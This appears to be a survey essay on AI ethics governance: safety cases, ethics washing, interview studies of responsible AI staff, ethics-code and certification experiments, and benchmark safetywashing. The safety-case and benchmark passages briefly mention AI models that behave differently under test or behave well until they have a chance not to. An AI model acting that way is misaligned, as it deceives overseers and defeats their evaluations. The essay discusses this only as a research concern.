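Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety assurance at the University of York, continued the dispute in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that AI safety researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but too little of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence for that. Safety cases for AI mostly begin when the model is finished and rely on testers having found nothing alarming. They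 leave out earlier decisions, such as what to put in the training data or whether to build a more capable model whose reasoning is harder to follow.

They also found more technical faults. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results support it. Other researchers read British military rules as letting testing end once a developer has made a single convincing case, but the armed forces keep reassessing equipment until they retire it. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company already wanted to do. A critic within AI safety had similarly worried that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and said that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York researchers reply that a proper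 safety case involves collecting evidence, including evidence of danger, from the start of development.

They also argue that the usual reason for trying safety cases on AI, their success in nuclear power and aviation, no longer applies if AI researchers leave out the features that made them work there. The point is fair, but it removes only one argument for AI safety cases, and a short case written late might still catch a serious mistake. Feakins and colleagues themselves consider the existing tests rigorous and want to keep them.

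Starting the safety case earlier would help with models that behave differently under test, because the argument would depend less on the final tests. It would also rely on decisions that outsiders can't observe, so someone independent would need access to the company's records. In many industries, regulators use a safety case to decide whether to approve a system. If the developer approves its own system, a thorough safety case mainly helps the developer understand what it is doing, which is useful but gives the people at risk no say.

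### Where the two critiques part

Khlaaf and West agree with the researchers at SaferAI that companies should not decide how much risk the public bears, that vague thresholds make promises impossible to check, and that competition is a bad reason to relax thresholds. They disagree about what to do before governments act. SaferAI wants companies to publish a risk tolerance now, while Khlaaf and West see company-made tolerances as the problem. SaferAI's argument is stronger on this point, because companies are already making the choice and a published number at least lets others object to it, although that number can also become the norm simply because it came first.

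SaferAI concentrates on catastrophes such as biological attacks and loss of control over AI. Khlaaf and West worry about unreliable systems that are killing people today, and they think talk of catastrophes helps to excuse these systems. A regulator could act on both concerns, but it would need different tests, because measuring a general model's ability to design a pathogen has little in common with measuring a targeting system's error rate in Gaza.

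They also disagree about how to measure risk. Campos and colleagues would ideally express a risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. On Starr's account, a government that only added up expected losses would be using the autocratic scale, which ignores whether the losses fall on a few people or many. Limiting the risk to any one person, as well as the total risk, would meet this objection. Kaminski's objection is harder to meet, because the more regulators rely on numbers, the less they notice unquantified harms, and estimates of deaths or dollars leave out wrongs that make nobody worse off.

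Better risk management would meet most of SaferAI's demands. It would also meet many of Khlaaf and West's if the public set the risk thresholds. People who object to a product's purpose, such as opponents of police surveillance, would still object however strict the thresholds were.

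## Studies of company documents and responsible AI staff

A risk threshold or an ethics review changes a product only if someone inside the company can enforce it. Researchers have investigated whether anyone can by analysing companies' published documents and interviewing responsible AI staff. The documents are easier to study, but they provide less evidence of what companies do.

### OpenAI's vocabulary

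Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, traced how OpenAI wrote about ethics, safety and alignment between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from the company's website and 180 research publications, some of which had outside co-authors. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe" and "safety" counted as one, and counted each concept's mentions by year. They also used software to sort common phrases into topics, and read the texts that used any form of the word "ethics". The table gives some of the yearly website counts.

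| Concept | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Safe | 16 | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 11 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |

Of the 424 OpenAI articles, 16 (3.8%) contained a form of "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article with the most uses announced a new chief compliance officer, and the word appeared only in the title of his old job at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but seven of them used the word in the text. The word was more common in the research publications, appearing in 17% of them. Two of the three publications that used it most had outside co-authors, which Wilfley and colleagues read as a sign that academic partners encourage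 the company to discuss ethics explicitly.

The counts in the "policy" row are hard to compare across years because the word's main meaning changed. In 2017 it mostly came from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its actions. Later it mainly referred to governance. The counts are also raw totals, so they rise when a company publishes more or longer articles. Comparing words within a single year avoids this second problem. In 2024, "safe" appeared almost a hundred times as often as "ethics".

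Wilfley and colleagues say that OpenAI "increasingly omits" the vocabulary of ethics. Their figures don't support this for the company's website, where the word "ethics" never appeared before 2019 and was most frequent in 2024. The word was always rare, though, while talk of safety and risk became more common.

They also report significant ethics washing, but they did not compare the company's words with its conduct, which that conclusion would require. OpenAI hardly mentions ethics, so it is an odd example of a company using ethical language to improve its reputation, unless "safety" counts as ethical language. It probably should, in which case the conclusion depends on whether OpenAI did what it said about safety. SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks have the same limit. The study shows that OpenAI presented its responsibilities to the public as a matter of safety and risk, but it can't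 show whether this changed what the company built or what its readers believed.

### Ethics staff and product teams

Three interview studies come closer to showing what companies do. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people at large technology companies with offices in California and drew on their own observations of the industry. Most of the interviewees were "ethics owners", who were responsible for ethics across several parts of a company. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019, most of them in the United States, and later discussed the results with 13 small groups at a conference workshop. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, and spent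 about 40 hours at talks and industry events.

Nearly all the ethics owners said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. One told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". Rakova and colleagues likewise found that most organisations acted only when journalists or regulators pushed them. Some staff made use of this pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

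In 2019 much responsible AI work was unofficial. Eleven of the 26 people in Rakova and colleagues' study did it outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be released. Volunteers also had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews, so preventing a problem could damage their careers.

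Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed did have official jobs in ethics, but they usually had no authority to make a product team change anything. Their colleagues were mostly friendly. The trouble came from how the companies worked:

- Product managers controlled time and money, and leaders set launch dates to please investors. Teams often consulted the ethics staff after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive.
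- Companies rewarded growth in revenue or users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving harmful activity alone would cost more than limiting it. He never saw evidence that strong.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships on which ethics staff relied. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

Ethics staff therefore had to persuade people one at a time. A doctoral student whom Ali and colleagues call Kate had worked at several companies, and she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams. She told them she was there to help them make a better product. This tactic is sensible, and it helps to explain the adoption effect. Staff without authority get changes made by showing that the changes improve the product, so they can most easily reduce harms whose removal also makes the product more attractive. The tactic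 is of little use when the product itself is the problem. Several people described a case where the right answer was not to use AI for a feature at all.

Some product teams never met the ethics staff. A director whom Ali and colleagues call Siva said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was "well-managed" and such issues rarely surfaced, though academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is far too small to estimate how common this is, but the replies are consistent with the other evidence.

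Raising concerns could also be risky. One man left a company where he had started the ethics work, because he expected to become a whistleblower if he found a problem near a launch, and he saw nothing to protect him. Several people said the pressure was worse for staff from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's stated policies and its practices or results "decoupling". Ali and colleagues prefer this explanation to a simple charge of ethics washing, and it fits the interviews better. Sincere people did the work, and it sometimes succeeded, depending on who was on the product team. The interviews are weaker evidence about the sincerity of senior executives, whom the researchers mostly did not interview. An executive who wanted ethics staff only for show could have produced the same results as one who cared but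 put launches first.

Metcalf and colleagues offer a broader explanation. They think ethics owners accept at least one of three common industry beliefs: that talented engineers are the right people to solve ethical problems, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market limits what a company can do. Ethics then becomes a set of checklists and software tools, which create the impression that someone has dealt with it. They compare this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which engineers and managers gradually accepted more danger while following their risk procedures. The comparison is a warning about what might happen, since Metcalf and colleagues did not follow any product through such a process.

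The three studies share some weaknesses. They rely on people who were willing to talk, and Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could bias the results in either direction, because frustrated people may be keener to talk, while those with the worst stories may be more afraid to. Some of the researchers also worked in the industry they studied, at Accenture, Spotify and Google. None of the studies measured whether responsible AI work made products less harmful.

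Some companies have since made the process more formal. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees already worked at companies with compulsory impact assessments and a committee that had to approve sensitive uses, and they mostly liked the system. Microsoft's pre-release reviews work similarly. Such requirements address one of the main complaints, that ethics staff are brought in late and only when invited. They may not satisfy the participants in Rakova and colleagues' workshop, where several groups wanted a veto that nobody could overrule, starting with whether the AI system was appropriate at all.

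### Responsibility along the supply chain

Even a strong ethics team sees only its own company's part of a system. An AI product may combine one company's model with another's data and a third's software, and the customer may use it for something none of those companies expected. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers about the questions in responsible AI guidelines. The engineers often felt that these questions were not theirs to answer, or that they had no power to act on them.

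They had some reason to feel this way. As Widder explains in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, developers may not know how someone else collected their data or what customers will do with their system. He compares OpenAI's response to criticism over ChatGPT's low-paid data workers with Nike's early response to criticism of sweatshops. Both companies pointed out that a subcontractor employed the workers. An engineer may be unable to trace the data, but a company that chooses its subcontractor can ask about wages.

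Later papers have extended this argument. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another and poor records make it hard to find out who could fix the problem. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that responsibility can also disappear within one organisation when several teams or levels of management share it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Widder and Nafus as showing that people take responsibility only for the components they control. None of these papers shows how often an identifiable harm goes unrepaired because nobody accepts responsibility for it.

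As in Raso's benefits office, the harm may come from how the parts fit together. This limits what even a powerful internal ethics office can achieve.

### Telling a symbolic ethics office from a serious one

In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) define ethics washing by behaviour because outsiders can rarely know what executives are thinking. A company is ethics washing when it advertises a commitment to ethics but doesn't follow it closely enough. One common method is to set up an ethics office that has no power, and they argue that Google's short-lived ethics council was an example.

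They take their account of power from a 1971 theory of organisations. In this theory, a department has power if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, if nobody else could easily do its job, and if it is central, meaning that its work is connected with that of other departments and the organisation would soon be in trouble without it. They turn this into a list of questions for journalists, auditors or regulators to ask. The first group concerns whether the office is genuine, for example whether it sets specific requirements and justifies them by its stated values. The second concerns whether it has power, including whether it can refuse a project and ever does. The third covers its budget, staff and independence, and who checks its work.

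Suppose a company called Hearthcheck sells software that helps landlords screen tenants. It has 600 engineers and an ethics office of six people, and it advertises that the office reviews every product. The office has banned the use of dismissed eviction cases because they are weak evidence about a tenant. Last year the company released 40 products and updates. The office reviewed 28, required changes to nine and refused one, but the head of product overruled the refusal.

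The office is genuine, because it sets a specific rule and has an ethical reason for it. It also copes with uncertainty by judging what regulators and courts will object to, and we can suppose that nobody else at the company understands both housing law and machine learning. Its centrality is harder to establish, because although most releases pass through the office, Hearthcheck would carry on without it and might even release software faster. On a strict reading, the office is therefore symbolic. That seems wrong because the office improved nine products, although Biddle and colleagues accept that a powerless office can do some good. They also treat power as a matter of degree, so on a more generous reading the office has a little power.

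The third group of questions is more revealing because it shows that the office is too small to review everything and that the company ignores the office's refusals when they are inconvenient. Biddle and colleagues call such offices under-resourced and selectively committed, and note that a company can use either kind for ethics washing even if the office has some power. Hearthcheck advertises that it reviews every product, but 12 releases were not reviewed, so its claim is false however "power" is defined.

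Suppose that large landlords refuse to buy screening software without the ethics office's approval. Hearthcheck then needs the office, so the office easily passes the test of centrality. Biddle and colleagues list such market pressure as one source of power, along with regulation and demands from investors or hard-to-replace staff. But the office's approval now helps to sell the software. A powerful office can reduce more harm per use than a symbolic one and also have a larger adoption effect. The criteria are good for detecting an office that does nothing, but they don't settle whether anyone should sell the product.

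Biddle and colleagues also argue that a company that advertises its ethics is obliged to answer serious questions about it, and that failing to answer is evidence of ethics washing. They accept that this evidence can mislead. The many refusals Ali and colleagues received suggest that it often would, because legal caution can keep good companies from answering as well as bad ones. A record of projects a company has turned down would be more convincing evidence than silence or a polished reply.

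### How often ethical concern stops a project

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, collected cases in which an organisation decided against building an AI system or stopped building or using one. They first searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 such cases from 2016 to 2025. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or about privacy and security, contributed to 81 of them.

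They then surveyed people who work on AI systems, recruiting them through professional networks. The 28 eligible participants described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that went ahead but that the participants thought should have been abandoned. Problems in development, such as poor data or weak performance, played a part in 14 of these 17 cases, and ethical concerns in only three.

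The two results differ so much mainly because of how the cases were found. An incident database collects scandals, so ethical concerns are bound to be common in it. In 77 of its 91 cases, the organisation had already released the system. By contrast, many of the projects in the survey ended before release, for reasons that no journalist would report. The survey is small, though, and people who answered an open call may not be typical.

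Neither source can show what share of all AI projects are stopped by ethical concerns, because nobody knows how many are proposed or dropped without publicity. In about 4% of the database's entries, an organisation abandoned a system at least partly because of ethical concerns. This suggests that organisations seldom abandon AI systems even after a public controversy, though the database may miss some cases. Some apparent abandonments were also temporary or partial. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh, and the hiring company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software but kept the software.

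In all three survey cases that involved ethical concerns, participants also named problems in development. The ethical concerns may have been decisive, or the project may have been failing anyway. Public explanations can be just as hard to interpret. Critics objected that Alpaca, a Stanford language model, produced misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned the cost of maintaining it.

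Chappidi and Singh suggest that opponents of a harmful system could argue more from cost, for example by pointing out how a lawsuit or public backlash would affect the budget. This tactic is much like Kate's and has a similar weakness. Some participants said their organisations might revive an abandoned project once they had more time or staff. A company that drops a system because it is too expensive may build it when it becomes cheaper, whereas an objection to the system's purpose would still apply.

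Most participants also said that their organisations had no specific process for deciding whether to build an AI system. Chappidi and Singh cite earlier research that found most responsible AI toolkits assume this decision has already been made. This adds evidence from practice to the complaint about "better building", which previously rested mostly on the wording of ethics statements.

### Industry money in ethics research

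Many academics depend on outside money, some of it from technology companies, so they may not be much better placed than employees to say that a product should not exist. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare this funding with the tobacco industry's funding of research. They argue that both industries used funding to look socially responsible, influence universities and the questions that scientists ask, and find academics who would be useful to them.

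The comparison with tobacco companies is a good reason to disclose and examine ethics funding, but similar methods don't prove similar effects. Tobacco companies wanted to cast doubt on whether smoking causes disease, which scientists could establish. Ethics funding is more likely to affect which questions people study. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the topics and conclusions of funded ethicists with those of similar ethicists without such funding.

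Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues describe the problem from the ethicists' side in *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. With self-driving cars, for example, they say questions about responsible use can displace the question of whether anyone needs the cars. They also tell two stories. In the first, based on a real case, a law lecturer called Sarah refuses to advise a surveillance project because she thinks it conflicts with human rights, but later discovers that the grant application named her as its ethics adviser anyway. She complains to the funding agency, gets no answer, and the project goes ahead. In the second, only loosely based on research, a doctoral student called Adam joins a project with a technology company and a government. The team promises to follow his ethical recommendations, then ignores or overrules them.

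These stories show how ethics washing can happen, but not how common it is. In a comment under the post, Paula Boddington, who has written a book on AI ethics, recalls taking a job as the ethicist on a genomics project almost 20 years ago. She says the research was already under way and she had almost nothing to do for three years. She believes the project had included the position to improve its chances of funding. The money came from the European Union, so a public funder that requires ethics can also end up paying for a symbolic position.

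Herzog and colleagues distinguish ethics washing from the steering of research, in which academics adopt a sponsor's questions. They say an individual researcher may be unable to detect either. A company might pay for a professorship because it expects a scandal, and the person who gets the job would never know. They therefore want academics to agree on limits together, which is also their answer to the replacement argument. They admit that academics find it hard to police one another, and that universities have little reason to turn down the money.

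### What outsiders don't see

People who do this work can reply that their successes are hidden. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, or about biases their own researchers found, unless someone outside exposes them. The public is therefore more likely to hear about a harmful feature that an ethics team missed than about the ones it stopped.

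The interviews partly support this reply. They describe work that someone judging responsible AI only by scandals would miss. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff got changes made, especially when a product team consulted them early. Volunteers in the study by Rakova and colleagues examined models before release, and sometimes their work led to a permanent team. Rakova and colleagues compare such staff to "tempered radicals", a term from management research for employees who change an organisation through small, persistent steps.

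But outsiders cannot tell hidden success from no success. The public would see the same single scandal if the team had stopped nothing and there had only ever been one harmful feature. The reply is therefore a good answer to critics who say that the work never achieves anything, but it gives little indication of how much the work achieves. Small changes may also add up to little if each one makes the product slightly better and none affects whether the company sells it.

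Companies could settle part of this dispute by publishing how many projects their ethics staff reviewed, changed, delayed and refused, and how often an executive overruled them. They could do this without naming products or revealing trade secrets. An independent auditor would need to check the figures, because a company could inflate them by counting trivial changes or refusals of projects it never meant to build.

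## Experiments on ethics codes, public opinion and safety benchmarks

Interviews with responsible AI staff describe their experiences but can't show what their company would have done without them. Experimenters can make that comparison on a small scale by giving an ethics code or a safety label to some people and not to others. They have done this with developers, consumers and voters, usually in hypothetical situations. Safety scores have to be tested differently, by comparing many models at once.

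### Ethics codes and developers' decisions

Published principles can change a product only if they change someone's decisions. In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American association of computer scientists, has this effect. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions developers had asked online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

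The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars cut their emissions only when they detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write software to evade tests, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. In another dilemma, only one student in the whole sample chose to copy company data to a personal hard drive, so the code could hardly have reduced that number.

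The result is weaker evidence against ethics codes than it first appears. With about 50 professionals in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compares a code with a general statement of good intentions. Participants reported what they would do, and no manager or deadline pressured them to choose differently. A code might matter most when an employee needs a reason to refuse an order, which the dilemmas did not test. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments in other fields where people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others that found no effect.

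McNamara and colleagues included the Volkswagen dilemma partly to test whether knowing about a famous scandal changes people's decisions. None of the 19 students who recognised the story would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. This fits what responsible AI staff told Rakova and colleagues, that asking what would happen if ProPublica found out could get a team's attention. But students who follow the news may simply be more careful. The study also gives some support to Munn's complaint that principles are toothless, though only for a code that people read once and nobody enforces, which is a different intervention from a compulsory review before release.

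### Safety labels and adoption

Experiments with certification labels give mixed support to the assumption, common among both companies and their critics, that a product sells better when it looks responsible. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and found that a label could increase trust in an AI system and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them.

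Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, came closer to measuring use than studies of trust alone do. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much of it to hand to an online bank's adviser. For one group, the adviser was investment software, with no information about its quality. A second group's software had a certificate for safe and ethical AI from TÜV, an agency best known in Germany for inspecting cars. A third group's software came with a mathematical proof that it worked as intended, and a fourth group had a certified human adviser.

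| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| Software, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| Certified software | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically verified software | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences between the three kinds of software were not significant for either trust or money, though participants said they understood the verified software better. When they later learned how the investment had turned out, the gain or loss changed their trust far more than certification had.

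These results do not rule out an adoption effect. People's answers varied so much that the true effect of the proof could plausibly be anything from a 6% fall to a 23% rise in the amount invested. A 23% rise in use of a product would nearly cancel the benefit of safeguards that remove a fifth of the harm per use. Participants also read a warning that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", which few advertisements would include.

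Labels may help most when people are undecided, which could explain the mixed results. According to *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), which reviews this research, a label may do little for a system that people already trust or thoroughly distrust. If so, responsible AI work would increase adoption mainly among the hesitant customers critics most hope to persuade, such as a school that likes a chatbot but worries about parents' complaints.

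Ethical language can also affect how people see a product without changing what they think of its conduct. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of three specific scenarios, but people who read it expected the technology to be easier to use and saw it as more benevolent. This is fairly close to what critics of ethics statements fear, although seeing a technology as benevolent does not necessarily lead people to buy it.

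Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, told 401 Americans about a fictional health insurer that either claimed or denied using AI, then revealed whether it did. Participants judged the insurer more harshly when its denial was false than when it was true, but a false claim of using AI made no difference. The experiment doesn't test ethics washing directly, because the lie concerned whether the company used AI, not whether its AI was safe or fair. Participants also learned the truth before they judged the company, so the experiment measures reactions to an exposed lie, whereas ethics washing matters most when nobody exposes it.

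Outside the laboratory, downloads of Anthropic's chatbot Claude surged in early 2026 after the Pentagon blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). Anthropic said that more than a million people signed up each day during the following week, and Fortune (2026) attributed the surge to people siding with the company's moral stance.

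That explanation is plausible but hard to separate from others. Anthropic was in the news all week, which would probably have attracted users anyway. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, linked the rise to anger at OpenAI, which had taken over a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude adds to Anthropic's business but not necessarily to the total use of AI. If Claude does less harm per use, the switch reduces harm. To measure the adoption effect across the industry, researchers would need to know how many of the new users had not used a chatbot before. Anthropic also lost a contract because of its refusal, so the episode is weak evidence about the effect of an ordinary ethics statement, which costs almost nothing to publish.

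### Voluntary measures and support for regulation

Critics also argue that voluntary measures weaken the demand for laws. The most direct experimental evidence comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. In an example from Malhotra's (2019) summary of the work, people first said how strongly they supported a strict law, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read that companies had promised to use either 30% or 70% recycled material, and that either half or all of the industry had joined. Finally, they said again how strongly they supported the law.

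Fairly modest promises reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the number of companies that made promises mattered more than how much they promised. The side favouring regulation won in 68% of the researchers' simulations when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry made the weaker promise, and 4% when it made the stronger one. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

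If this carries over to AI, the critics' claim is strongest for shared standards and weakest for a single company's ethics board. Most leading developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which SaferAI scored poorly, and these look rather like broad but shallow self-regulation. However, people in the experiments answered soon after reading about the promises, before any opponent could point out how little the promises required, as someone usually would in a real campaign.

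Another pair of studies suggests the opposite. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) examines practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. It reports that public support for a law requiring such a practice could increase when companies announced that they would adopt it, depending on people's political orientation. People may take a company's promise as a sign that the problem is real and affordable to solve.

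The two results are compatible because the researchers asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than the voluntary measure, while the later studies asked about making the measure itself compulsory. If the same holds for AI, published safety frameworks would help to pass laws like California's, which requires companies to have them, and make it harder to pass a ban. Neither set of experiments tested this for AI, but it would explain why defenders and critics of voluntary frameworks can each point to political effects that support their view.

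Surveys show that the public mostly favours regulating AI. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary proposals, which varied at random in whether they aimed for safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

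People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that emphasized safety than one that emphasized innovation. They were only about three points more likely to choose government control than self-regulation. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries also had no clear preference. This is awkward for critics, since hiring and management software is one of the areas where they most want public rules.

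Direct questions produce larger gaps. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), American voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. People answer more firmly when asked about one choice on its own than when choosing between whole packages, so the poll probably overstates how much the issue would sway a voter. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), only 9.1% of the 1,690 American adults surveyed thought that the rules proposed by AI companies were designed primarily to protect the public, which is a reason to doubt that corporate promises reassure many people.

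These surveys measure what people want, but not whether voluntary safeguards change it. Surveys of trust offer slightly more direct evidence, but their findings differ. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people who trust AI more may support government intervention less. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Any link between trust and opposition to regulation could also arise because people who dislike regulation are more inclined to trust AI.

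In AI Policy Institute polling, which bears more directly on the option of not building, support for banning local data centres fell by about a third, from 57% to 38%, when the pollsters offered safety standards as an alternative. Some of this fall is to be expected whenever a question gains a middle option, and legal standards differ from company promises. Critics could still read the result as evidence that safeguards make a ban less popular, and defenders could read it as evidence that many people had wanted safeguards all along.

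### Whether safety scores measure safety

Developers often support a claim that a model is safe with its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A score can rise because the developer made the model safer or because the model became more capable in general. Safetywashing means presenting work as progress in safety when it mainly reflects greater capability or serves public relations. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to tell which benchmarks leave room for it:

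1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put the tests on a common scale.
2. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score per model. The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores along which the models differ most. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results.
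3. They gave the same models a set of safety benchmarks, and reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer.
4. For each safety benchmark, they calculated how closely the models' ranking matched their ranking by capability.

The last step uses Spearman's correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, *m* is the number of models and there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/[*m*(*m*² − 1)]. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences sum to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite ones −100%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

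| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
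| TAP | Resisting prompts that another model designs to defeat safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. A developer could therefore improve its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model, then report the improvement as safety work. But more capable models were also more sycophantic and contained more information that could help someone build a weapon.

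The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while the root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of a penalty for misjudged confidence and a penalty for being wrong, so lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is always 90% confident and is right 95% of the time scores better, at 0.05² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05, even though it is worse calibrated.

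Companies sometimes report the wrong measure. Ren and colleagues cite Google DeepMind, which reported results from one part of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety result. The questions in that part have clear answers, and the benchmark's designers included them as a contrast to the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Its correlation with capability was 76.8%. Such a mistake can be unintentional. Ren and colleagues say that safetywashing can come from public relations, but also from people assuming that a safety team's work must be about safety, and from researchers framing ordinary work as safety to win grants.

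The main objection to the analysis is that a score can track capability and still measure a real reduction in harm. If a larger model gives patients fewer false answers about their medicines, fewer of them will take the wrong dose, even if the improvement comes from general capability rather than safety work. Ren and colleagues accept this, writing that when a benchmark captures a real safety property and correlates with capability, the property will probably improve as models grow. They advise focusing research on problems that growth will not fix. A high correlation is therefore a reason to doubt a company's claim that it did special safety work, but not its claim that the product now makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

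A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, either, since randomly assigned scores would also have a correlation near zero. The borderline figures are imprecise because so few models were tested. Discrim-Eval's 33.2% is roughly compatible with a true value anywhere from just below zero to above 60%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations could differ for today's much more capable systems. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring them again as training methods change.

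Ren and colleagues' strongest claim is that alignment theory, which reasons from possible catastrophes to research problems, is counterproductive. Their data show that popular alignment benchmarks mostly measure how useful people find a model. But many alignment theorists worry about other problems, such as a capable model that behaves well until it has a chance not to, and Ren and colleagues concede that current alignment benchmarks don't capture such cases. That is a good argument for better benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the theorists are worrying about the wrong thing.

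## What companies did when their commitments became costly

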